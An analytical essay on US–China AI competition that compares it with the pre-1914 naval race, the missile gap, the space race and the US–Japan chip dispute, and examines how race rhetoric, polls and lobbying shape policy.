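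Participants in such talks tend to defend them on narrower grounds. In a Brookings (2026) discussion of the institution's unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University, David Edelman said that official talks rest on "mutual interest", not mutual trust. Teng, a commentator in China Daily, made the same case from the Chinese side, calling cooperation "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession and recalling that Washington and Moscow cooperated on nuclear risks while competing fiercely.

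*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practice on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. Export controls, open models and access to American models would stay off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander also want senior officials and technical experts in the same delegation, because they think the Geneva talks stalled partly for lack of this mix.

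The plan has a good chance of surviving a quarrel between the two governments because it requires neither to give up anything it values. For the same reason, it would not restrain the fiercest parts of the competition. The governments could still cut off each other's supplies of chips and minerals without breaking the plan's rules.

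## Comparing it with other technology competitions between states

The United States and the Soviet Union kept their hotline and their Incidents at Sea Agreement working while they built thousands of missiles. People who compare AI with earlier contests usually want to know how the competition will end, as well as find examples of rules like these. They tend to choose the outbreak of war in 1914 if they expect a war, and the 1975 docking of American and Soviet spacecraft if they hope for cooperation.

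A comparison works better when it goes feature by feature, using the four tests of stakes, aims, conduct and rules. It then helps to look for a difference that could have changed the outcome. A handful of cases can show how particular things happen, such as how a government comes to overestimate a rival, but not how often such competitions end in war.

### The naval race before 1914

In 1897 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the new head of Germany's naval office, began planning a fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's. He wanted it to be strong enough that fighting it would leave Britain exposed to France and Russia, even though he did not expect it to beat the Royal Navy. He planned to use this threat to force Britain to make diplomatic concessions. Germany passed five navy laws between 1898 and 1912.

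Britain had much more at stake in the naval race than Germany. By 1900 Britain got 58% of its calories from overseas, so an enemy that controlled the sea could have starved it. Germany had Europe's largest army and could come second at sea without losing its independence. No agreement limited the number of ships. From 1905 the British navy planned a blockade of the German coast, and German leaders feared a surprise attack on their fleet like Britain's attack on Copenhagen in 1807.

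Britain tried to slow its naval building in December 1907, when the Admiralty proposed only one dreadnought (the new type of battleship) and one armoured cruiser for the following year. In March 1908 Germany raised its rate from three large ships a year to four. This is evidence against the idea that both sides acted only out of fear, although Tirpitz had assumed that his bill for the increase would not alarm anyone in London.

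A misreading worsened British alarm about the German navy in the autumn of 1908, when the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany had started an extra battleship. In fact, a shipbuilder in Danzig had asked for a contract early to avoid laying off workers. In October the *Daily Telegraph* printed remarks in which the Kaiser presented himself as Britain's friend, but they did not calm its readers. The British government then approved eight ships in 1909, for which the arms industry and others had campaigned.

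Britain and Germany tried to negotiate over their naval race in February 1912, when Britain's war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin. Germany was willing to accept British superiority at sea if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war. Britain already had that superiority and saw no reason to make the promise. Germany cut back its shipbuilding anyway, because it needed the money for its army as Russia's grew. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 20 dreadnoughts in commission and Germany had 15. The war began in the Balkans and not over ships, but the naval race had pushed Britain closer to France.

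The Danzig contract and the failure of 1912 both apply well to AI. The contract was a commercial decision that looked like a military one from abroad, and most AI development consists of commercial decisions. The failure of 1912 shows why the side that is ahead may refuse a treaty, which fits Trump's attitude to joint rules in 2026.

The Anglo-German naval race differs from the AI competition in both its aims and its technology. Tirpitz built his fleet to coerce Britain, and China's published AI plans contain no similar aim. Battleships also had no civilian use, whereas AI does, so China would want good models even if the United States did not exist.

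### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies had to guess how many such missiles would follow. These were their figures for 1961:

| When they made the estimate | Soviet long-range missiles or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Perhaps 500, by 1961 or 1962 |
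| Early 1960 | 140 to 200 by the middle of the year |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25; the Air Force dissented at about 50 |
| Actual number | 4 |

The last estimate comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and the actual number from Day's *Of myths and missiles*. Even in the month the agencies revised their figure, views within the government ranged from "a few" missiles to 125, according to a memo the State Department has since published.

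The missile gap favoured the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviet Union never had more long-range missiles in place than the United States during those years.

Several ordinary mistakes led Americans to overestimate the number of Soviet missiles. Until January 1960 the estimates described what Soviet factories could build, and people compared that with what the United States planned to build. The highest estimates came from the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own. American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so nobody could rule out missiles in the rest, and Day describes Air Force generals insisting that there could be large numbers there.

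Khrushchev encouraged the belief in a missile gap. He told his son that the number of missiles "wasn't so important" as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. The belief also suited the Democrats in the 1960 election, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it. The head of the CIA briefed him on Soviet missiles that July, but the briefing did not settle the question because the intelligence agencies still disagreed.

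Satellite photographs settled the argument over whether the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles in 1961, but the build-up continued. The United States had 1,054 long-range missiles by 1967, the year President Johnson admitted in private remarks that "we were building things we didn't need to build".

The Soviet threat was real. The September 1961 estimate forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and a later estimate published by the State Department put the number at 105 to 120 in October 1963. The Air Force had expected about 250. The agencies had badly misjudged the existing Soviet force, but once they had good photographs, they forecast the next two years rather well. Soviet leaders had skipped a clumsy first missile to mass-produce a better one.

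Claims about China also confuse the possible with the probable. China has the electricity, engineers and money to pool its chips for a secret superintelligence project, but that is not evidence that it has done so. Altman went further in 2017, when he warned of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and treated the possibility as fact. Estimates of hidden quantities are still poor. The range of estimates for chips smuggled into China in 2024 is proportionally about as wide as the range for Soviet missiles in September 1961.

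However, anyone can use a released model, and many Chinese ones are free to download. Government testers corrected the exaggerated reports about Kimi K3 within about a week, while the mistaken belief in a missile gap lasted four years. A similar mistake about AI is more likely to concern things outsiders can't test, such as unreleased models, chip stocks and military systems.

### From the space race to a joint flight

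The space race between the United States and the Soviet Union began with a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads. It was mainly a contest for prestige, since neither country could conquer the other from the Moon, but both governments knew that its engineering was close to that of missiles.

Kennedy offered to cooperate with the Soviet Union during the space race. He raised the idea with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, and in March 1962 he suggested joint uncrewed exploration of the lunar surface, according to The Space Review. In a speech to the United Nations on September 20, 1963, he proposed a joint expedition to the Moon. *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963) reported that the Soviet delegates seemed delighted and that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called the speech "very good".

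Nothing came of the American offer to collaborate. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), Khrushchev reportedly said no in Vienna, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first. Some historians think he saw the offer as a trick to open up Soviet society. China had similar grounds to distrust the US offer of H200 chips.

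The two countries moved towards cooperation in small steps after the United States landed on the Moon in July 1969. They had already signed a treaty on rescuing astronauts, and the Soviet Union offered help under it when an explosion crippled Apollo 13 in April 1970. Later that year, according to NASA, its head and the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences exchanged letters that led to talks about rescuing each other's crews. Their spacecraft could not dock with each other, which a rescue would require. On May 24, 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, signed an agreement to develop a common docking system. An Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft docked in July 1975 and stayed together for about 47 hours.

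Political support had made the joint flight possible. Astronomy's *50 years since the ‘Handshake in Space’* quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, telling NASA officials in 1971, "As long as you stick to space, do anything you want to do." The flight did little to change the wider relationship. Détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s, had collapsed by the end of the decade, and no American spacecraft docked with a Soviet or Russian one again until 1995.

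The engineers needed to agree on the docking equipment, the cabin air and a flight plan, but neither side had to hand over its rocket designs. States could exchange methods for testing AI models in a similarly limited way, if testers can compare methods without revealing how the models were built or which weaknesses they found. This is harder than agreeing on docking equipment, because people can learn something dangerous from a good test for dangerous abilities.

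The United States and the Soviet Union built their docking system after the Americans had won the race to the Moon, when there was little left to lose by cooperating. The AI competition has no comparable endpoint, and a lead is worth a great deal of money. The United States and China would have to cooperate while still competing, as Kennedy tried and failed to do with the Soviet Union during the Moon race.

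### The chip dispute between the United States and Japan

The American quarrel with Japan over memory chips is the best example of why hostile talk should be distinguished from hostile relations. Japanese companies went from 5% to 90% of the market for DRAM, the main type of memory chip, in four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987). The American chip industry lost more than 40,000 jobs in 1985. Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, complained that the Japanese were "out to slit our throats", and Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor declared an economic war.

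American officials talked about security too. In October 1986 Fujitsu offered $200 million for Fairchild, a struggling California chipmaker. A Pentagon official, Stephen Bryen, warned that the United States "could lose the technology race by default". Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige attacked the sale in public, and Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. Fairchild already had a French-controlled owner, and the government had settled its security concerns about that in 1979. One official called the security argument "a red herring", but it had some basis. The National Security Agency used supercomputers that depended on a special type of chip made by Fujitsu and Fairchild, and it feared that a merged company might withhold the chips.

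The public shared the alarm. The Holmes Report's *Japan Inc Meets Our Town USA* (1990) cites a finding that 68% of Americans considered Japan's economic threat more serious than the Soviet military one. Yet Japan was a close ally that relied on American forces for its defence. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) found little evidence that foreign competitors intended to destroy the American industry, although many people described the situation in Cold War terms.

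According to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), Japan promised in a 1986 agreement to stop selling chips abroad below cost and to help foreign companies win 20% of its market within five years. On March 27, 1987, President Reagan announced 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods because Japan had not complied. Irwin calls this the first and largest such retaliation against Japan since the Second World War. Reagan said in the announcement that the tariffs would end once Japan stopped selling below cost in other countries and improved access to its own market (Reagan Library, 1987). A month later, in his *Radio Address to the Nation on Free Trade* (1987), he referred to "our good friend Japan."

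Reagan kept precisely to those terms. Of the sanctions, $135 million were for sales below cost, and 60% of that amount, or $81 million, was for DRAMs. Compliance on Japanese DRAM prices then rose from 59% to 85%, which closed 26 of the 41 points to full compliance, or 63% of the gap. Reagan therefore lifted 63% of the $81 million, or $51 million, according to his *Statement on Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade* (1987). He suspended another part of the sanctions in November.

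The 1986 semiconductor agreement had mixed results. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese semiconductor market reached 20.2% at the end of 1992. But Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, found that the agreement's minimum prices hurt American industry more than Japanese. These prices guaranteed high profits on memory chips, about 90% of which came from Japanese companies.

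Americans once said many of the same things about Japan that they now say about China, including complaints about subsidies, copying and closed markets, so such language alone is poor evidence of adversarial rivalry. But Washington has acted differently toward China. It wanted to sell more chips to Japan, and Tokyo knew what it had to do to end the US penalties. Since 2022, Washington has restricted chip sales to China without saying what Beijing could do to get the controls lifted. It has loosened them for its own reasons, such as revenue.

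Japan's alliance with the United States mattered at least as much, because it gave Japan strong reasons to settle with the country that defended it. China has its own nuclear weapons and controls much of the world's rare earth supply, and in 2025 it responded to American pressure by applying pressure in return.

### AI competition among allies

The United States also competes over AI with Europe, Britain, Japan and the Gulf states, and some of this competition is friendly. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models together and publish joint results, which neither would be likely to do with a government it feared. Japan's SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors. Google DeepMind does leading research in London, and no British government has treated its American ownership as an attack.

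The stakes are mostly jobs, tax revenue and influence. European governments spend public money on AI data centres and want the French AI company Mistral to succeed so that they depend less on American companies. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral. None of this is meant to stop American companies from building better models.

Washington's conduct has been less friendly than that of its allies. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped exports of advanced chips to 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, a NATO ally. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. That December, American trade officials named Mistral among the European companies they might penalise in a dispute over EU digital rules.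 Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule before it took effect, and the other two measures were threats. But European governments could no longer rule out coercion by Washington.

The Gulf states fit the description least. They can buy American chips because they have money and energy, but the sales come with conditions. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips to G42 and the same number to Saudi Arabia's Humain, subject to security requirements. The relationship is a bargain between partners, and it depends on how each side deals with China.

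The real examples of friendly competition in AI are between states such as Britain and France, or Japan and Britain, that don't threaten to cut each other off. America's relationships with Britain, Japan and the EU are still benign in the most important sense, because none of the three expects to fight the United States over AI. Greenland is the one case that undermines general confidence that force won't be used, but that quarrel is about territory.

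Washington can also easily accept allied success in AI while no ally has a company that rivals the three American leaders. Nobody knows how the United States would respond if Mistral took most of the world market, but the dispute with Japan suggests it would use tariffs, pressure and blocked takeovers rather than a permanent ban on selling chips to France.

### The objection to "arms race"

Several American writers argued in 2019 that an arms race was the wrong comparison for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) described machine learning as a toolbox of methods that can recognise objects or write symphonies, and doubted that anyone could define "winning" in this field. They did not regard AI as a strategic weapon and expected it to improve existing things like drones by small steps for the foreseeable future.

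According to HSToday's summary, Justin Sherman argued for New America that the phrase implies one country gains everything and the other loses, although the American and Chinese AI industries depended on each other. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* added that both countries were pulling ahead of the rest of the world, so progress by one need not set the other back.

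None of these writers denied the military danger, but they objected to judging all of AI by its military uses. Pascal and Hwang wanted the United States to stay ahead in military AI, and the Brookings paper described an acute security dilemma between the two armed forces.

The claim about a toolbox has held up least well. In 2019 a program that recognised faces could not write code or plan an attack. By 2026 a single model could do many kinds of work, and developers who made it better at programming usually made it better at hacking too. In the July 2026 tests, the best American models came close to completing a simulated attack on a company network. AI is still a general-purpose technology, but its civilian and military uses are harder to separate because the same product now often has both.

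Governments and criminals also use these abilities outside tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The 2019 forecast of small steps was therefore wrong for cyber operations.

The same episode shows why battleships are still a poor comparison. If Anthropic was right, the hackers were using an American company's commercial product in violation of its rules, and the company caught them because it could see what they were doing. Britain did not supply Germany's dreadnoughts, so it could not monitor their use in this way.

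Military uses outside hacking look more like what Pascal and Hwang expected. In spring 2026, a chatbot helping an analyst with a familiar job reportedly misjudged the cargo of a Chinese ship. The mistake could have had terrible results, but the chatbot had not replaced the aircraft or the troops. Less is publicly known about autonomous weapons, and both armed forces have reasons to limit what they disclose.

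There is also little evidence, even in cyber operations, that either side is building mainly in response to the other, as it would in an arms race. American companies improve their models to win customers and beat each other, and the models get better at hacking as they improve in general. Officials in both countries have cited the other's AI as a reason for concern, so both sides are reacting to some extent. Showing that this is the main reason they are building would require evidence from military budgets and orders, most of which are secret.

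"Arms race" is therefore a poor description of AI competition as a whole. It plausibly fits hacking tools and some weapons, though this is unproven. Competition can also be hostile without being an arms race, since a government can try to cripple another country's industry without building weapons.

The objection does matter for rules on general-purpose technology, which have to cover how people use it. Washington and Moscow could limit missiles by counting them, but counting copies is not a sensible way to limit an AI model that also does people's accounts. Rules on use are easy to write but hard to check. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not hack to steal business secrets for commercial gain, but according to the Brookings paper, there were reports within a few years that China had started again.

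### What carries over

| Case | Result on the four tests | Applies to the United States and China | Does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval race | Hostile, unmanaged | Commercial acts that look military; a leader unwilling to sign | A weapon with one use; an open plan to coerce |
| Missile gap | Hostile, barely managed | Worst-case estimates from people who gain by them | A product that outsiders could not test |
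| Space race | Hostile, managed from the late 1960s | Narrow technical cooperation between rivals | A finish line; little money at stake |
| US–Japan chips | Benign, managed | Trade grievances described as a security threat | An alliance; stated terms for ending penalties |
| AI among allies | Mostly benign, loosely managed | Fear of depending on American suppliers | No serious challenger to the American lead |

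Of the five cases, the missile gap seems the most useful for judging claims about China's abilities, and the dispute with Japan seems the most useful for judging what politicians say. Neither helps much in judging the American chip controls, because none of the five includes a long effort to keep a major technology from a whole country.

The nearest precedent for the chip controls is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and other advanced goods to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom was part of an openly hostile relationship, so the comparison supports an adversarial reading of the chip controls. But the West already sold the Soviet Union little high technology, so the restrictions cost Western companies relatively little. China was one of Nvidia's largest markets, and American companies have lobbied to keep selling there.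 CoCom's members never faced a decision like the American one over whether to approve the export of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to the country the controls are meant to hold back.

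## Finding out what the choice of words changes

In the 1980s American executives talked about Japanese chipmakers as enemies, but Washington still treated Japan as an ally. People who object to the phrase "AI race" think words can do more damage than that. They object to framing, which is the use of words and comparisons to present an issue as one kind of problem rather than another. They usually argue that race talk may change what the public wants, what governments do, and how the rival country behaves. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a slogan could persuade voters whom officials ignore, and officials in Beijing could ignore American speeches and watch the chip rules instead.

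### How AI becomes a security matter

The political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed the idea of securitisation in the 1990s to explain how calling something a security threat licenses exceptional measures. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers something essential to the country. If an audience accepts the claim, which it may not, the government can then do things that would normally meet resistance, such as banning trade or spending money in secret. The theory explains how governments get permission to act, but leaves open whether the threat is real and whether they should act.

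Heeks and He find that writers on AI describe the use of security language differently in the two countries. In the United States, much of it comes from companies with something to sell and from the security and intelligence agencies. In China it comes from the central government and is partly meant for a domestic audience. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng, whom they cite, argues that Beijing uses security language to get local governments, companies and academics to work on AI. Zeng also thinks that each country's security language reinforces the other's.

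Exceptional measures don't necessarily weaken safety rules. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, observed that the two documents put AI safety firmly within national security and promoted tests of the most capable models. The administration dislikes "AI safety" as a reason for regulation, but it can apparently accept some of the same tests as a defence against hackers.

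Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge gave the best-known early warning about race rhetoric in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the dangers of the rhetoric from those of an actual race and those of somebody winning it. Rhetoric could do harm even if nobody was seriously racing, because people who believe they are in a race cut corners on safety and become less willing to talk to the other side. It could also start a real race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, repeats the argument and adds that research groups and companies would also cooperate less. The argument was speculative, and in 2018 there was almost no evidence to test it against.

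### Experiments on the public

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the early test. They divided 2,000 American adults at random into four groups, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the results, published in 2019. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three of the groups then read a short news article as well:

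- One article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- Another warned that the arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The last gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

The fourth group read no article. All four groups then gave their views on two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

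Only the Musk article had a clear effect: it reduced agreement with military investment. GovAI reports a 27% drop, which is hard to interpret for answers on an agree–disagree scale. The nationalist article did not make people noticeably more hawkish. On average, Americans weakly agreed with both statements, and the two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, between 12% and 15% of each group gave no usable answer to either statement, and the articles did not significantly change that share.

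The Musk result is weak evidence that the frame matters. The Hawking article carried the same warning and had no clear effect, so the messenger or the exact wording may have mattered more than the frame. Zhang and Dafoe also made six comparisons, testing each of three articles on two statements. If none of the articles had an effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still show at least one apparent effect about 26% of the time.

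The lack of other effects is also weak evidence. The opening text told everyone, including the group without an article, that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compared different messages about a race and could not show how people who hear of a race differ from people who don't, which is the comparison that matters most for Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument.

Zhang and Dafoe also tested a smaller change of wording in the same survey. They asked some people whether "AI" should be carefully managed, others about "robots" and others about "AI and robots", and the answers did not differ significantly.

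Newer experiments use better designs, but most of them address a different question. The closest is Edmund Cheng's *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (2026), a set of three linked studies that Cheng presented at the University of Hong Kong. The first examined social media discussion of a domestic hardware company under sanctions, a well-known foreign AI system and a celebrated domestic one. Stories about foreigners victimising the hardware company later appeared in people's judgements of the foreign AI. In the second, a preregistered survey experiment, messages about a technological threat to the nation significantly lowered people's positive feelings towards the foreign system. In the third, Cheng told people that the same AI model, with the same performance, came from their own country, from a rival power or from an international open-source community.

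Across the three studies, Cheng concludes that people judge AI by its nationality as well as by what it can do. This supports the claim about opinion with evidence from outside the United States. But the summary gives only the direction of the effect, not its size, and people can like a foreign chatbot less without wanting their government to race.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to companies that adopt AI. This shows that framing can change opinions about AI policy, but neither version mentioned China, so the study did not test the effect of framing competition with China.

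### Why the polls seem to disagree

Polls can show how much AI leadership matters to the public, but not what effects a frame has. In *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial*, RAND (2025) asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% chose 6 or higher and 37% chose 10. RAND read this as a "resounding yes" to the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win.

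Answers change when a poll asks about a trade-off. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, a March 2025 poll, found that 62% of voters wanted strict rules to make AI "safe and fair" even if they slowed innovation, while 20% wanted fewer rules. That wording favors strict rules, since few people will say they are against fairness. But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, which covers an April 2026 poll, a majority still chose stricter rules when told they might mean ceding the lead to China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, March 2026) reported a similar ranking from a poll commissioned by a coalition of actors, musicians and writers.

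These results are compatible. Many Americans want their country to lead but would accept slower progress for the sake of safety. A politician who quotes only the support for leading can make the public sound much keener on a race than it is.

RAND's survey also suggests that the frame may matter less than what people already think of China. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that this worry comes from views of China in general. If so, changing how officials talk about AI would not remove it.

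Many people are also wrong about who is ahead. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults from June 22 to 28 and found they were three times as likely to say China was more advanced in developing AI as to say the United States was, though many were unsure. The best models at the time were American, with a lead of around six months. Alarmed talk about a Chinese lead could have produced the mistaken belief, but so could cheap Chinese apps on people's phones.

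*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Respondents in all three preferred government authority over AI to company authority. Years of talk about a race do not seem to have persuaded the Chinese or American public that regulation is unnecessary.

### The China argument in lobbying

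American federal policy has been looser than these polls would suggest, so if race talk affects policy, it probably does so through something other than public opinion. Lobbying is the obvious candidate, and Transformer has collected many examples.

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, warned the Senate that restrictions on uses such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. He was testifying after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a Meta-funded group ran television and Facebook advertisements about an AI race with China, and the group's head argued that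 a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

OpenAI's submission to the White House for the 2025 Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. According to The Wire China, American companies have invoked competition with China to ask for energy infrastructure, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. Letting companies train on novels without paying the novelists could help American models a little, but its connection to defence is weak. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

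Warnings about losing an AI race to China have had a limited effect on US regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, but his veto message didn't mention China. It objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned of losing to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that again spoke of a race with adversaries, but he already agreed with that argument.

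Sometimes the argument for a decision was clearly made afterward. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, and DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right. R1 can't have been the reason for the repeal, because the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024.

Spending is better evidence of the lobbyists' influence. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI were urging it to spend more because of China. But ChatGPT came out and Russia invaded Ukraine in those same years, and either event would have been a reason to spend more on military AI.

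People also use the race frame to argue for opposite policies. In the dispute over chip sales to China, Amodei opposed the sales and Nvidia supported them, but both argued from the need for America to win. The frame may determine which arguments people in Washington will listen to, but it does not imply a particular policy.

### The bargain of safety for speed

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri of Peking University's School of Transnational Law, examines the most common use of the frame, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This is the belief that a country should give up safety oversight because each month gained does more for its security than any reduction in risk from oversight would. He accepts national security as the aim for the sake of argument and asks whether the sacrifice achieves it.

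Suppose cutting rules gains a country g months on its rival, each month is worth v to its security, and the looser rules add an expected harm r. The sacrifice pays if

gv > r.

Suppose, with invented values, that deregulating alone gains a country three months, that each month is worth 2, and that deregulating does a harm of 4. The country that deregulates alone gains 6 and loses 4, so it comes out 2 ahead, and its careful rival loses 6. If both deregulate, neither gains time and each loses 4. The result is another prisoner's dilemma, which explains the title.

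Abiri's answer is that the gain is much smaller than the companies claim and the harm much larger. He makes three points:

- A lead does not last, because AI spreads so quickly. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- Rules cost little speed and can even help, since companies and investors like to know where they stand. Environmental standards, he argues, did not kill the car industry.
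- Deregulation damages security directly, first through cyberattacks and disinformation, later by making biological weapons easier to build, and in the long run through systems that nobody can control.

The first point is weaker than it looks, because it relies on a percentage gap, which is a poor measure of a lead. Measured in months, the lead has lasted, because American developers replaced each model before Chinese companies caught up with it. A six-month lead can last for years this way, even though no single model stays ahead for long.

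Much of the research Abiri draws on about the burden of rules concerns environmental regulation, and AI rules vary widely. Publishing a safety plan takes almost no time away from development. A compulsory three-month review before every release would halve a six-month lead in public releases, though the developer could keep using and improving the model privately during the review.

The third point is the strongest because some risks, such as a model helping a criminal break into a hospital, exist whether or not China is catching up.

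China has not matched the American cuts either. Since 2023 its developers have had to pass a government security assessment before offering many AI services to the public. The assessments deal largely with political content, so they are not a good model for safety regulation. But they take time, and China's companies have still stayed within months of the leaders. Americans who argue that regulation would make their country lose the race have to explain why China has kept up despite these rules.

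### How the race metaphor looks from China

The clearest Chinese criticism of the race metaphor is *Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who hopes to build "technical confidence" between the two countries. Xiao argues that the metaphor hides how far AI depends on shared research, people and supply chains, and that it rewards speed over safety. The most serious objection is that it damages trust. If officials believe one side's gain is the other's loss, they will read even a precaution as an offensive move, and anyone who proposes cooperation will seem to be conceding an advantage.

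In Xiao's view, AI makes this worse because a failure can look like an attack. A government that thinks it is in a race will be quicker to mistake a malfunction for a deliberate act, and fast systems leave it less time to find out. Xiao proposes that the two countries handle shared risks separately from their competition over capabilities, without ending that competition. They would start with small steps such as agreeing on terms and running joint exercises on system failures.

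Events in Washington partly support the point about conceding an advantage. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. By September Bessent was leading the talks with China. The frame made cooperation politically risky for an opposition senator, but it did not stop an administration that wanted to cooperate.

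*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) calls race narratives "performative", meaning that they can bring about what they describe. Once each side assumes that the other will take advantage of any restraint, speeding up looks rational to both. The article appeared after the September summit in Beijing Review, a state magazine, and its writer, Edemilson Paraná, is a guest contributor. It is therefore better evidence of what Beijing likes foreigners to read than of what Chinese officials believe. In January, Babic and Wong (2026) had also called the "AI race" a misnomer. Wong is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong.

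Such essays are arguments about how a government might react. Yeling Tan, Mark Dallas, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked for an actual reaction in *Driven to Self-Reliance* (2025), tracing phrases through roughly half a million articles on science and technology from more than 650 Chinese newspapers between 2005 and 2021. Many parts of the Chinese state have their own newspaper, so a phrase that spreads from one to another gives a rough picture of an idea moving through the government.

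They found two sudden changes. Terms such as "network security" and "data sovereignty" became much more common from late 2013, after the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed how deeply American intelligence had penetrated foreign computer systems. Terms such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance" became much more common in 2018, when the Trump administration threatened to cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from the American technology it needed. Official policy documents changed similarly at about the same times, and the Chinese government reorganised its institutions to give more weight to resilience and central control.

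In Programmable Mutter's *Why China is going it alone on technology*, Farrell calls the finding "correlation, not causation" and points out that nobody can know what China would have done if Washington had left ZTE and Huawei alone. He and his colleagues considered whether Xi's rise to power in 2012 could explain the changes instead, and thought it could not.

This is the best evidence that American behaviour changes Chinese policy, but it gives little support to the claim about words, because China was responding to actions. Snowden revealed American spying, and the order against ZTE nearly put the company out of business. The evidence that American language influenced anyone in China is mostly a remark Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai about the Action Plan's first line.

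### The case that words matter little, or that hard words are right

A sceptic can argue that governments base their policies on their interests and then choose language to match. American chip policy since 2022 fits this view well.

| When | How Washington described the contest | What it did about chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Competition to manage responsibly | Imposed broad restrictions on China |
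| July 2025 | A race for "global dominance" | Let Nvidia sell a weaker chip to China again |
| September to November 2026 | A "truly great friendship" between the leaders | Restricted Chinese access to chips abroad |

In these three episodes, milder language generally came with stricter rules, which is not what we would expect if language drove policy. A Chinese official who judged Washington by its vocabulary would have been wrong each time. Still, three hand-picked cases prove nothing in general, and a president may well talk warmly to soften a blow he has already planned.

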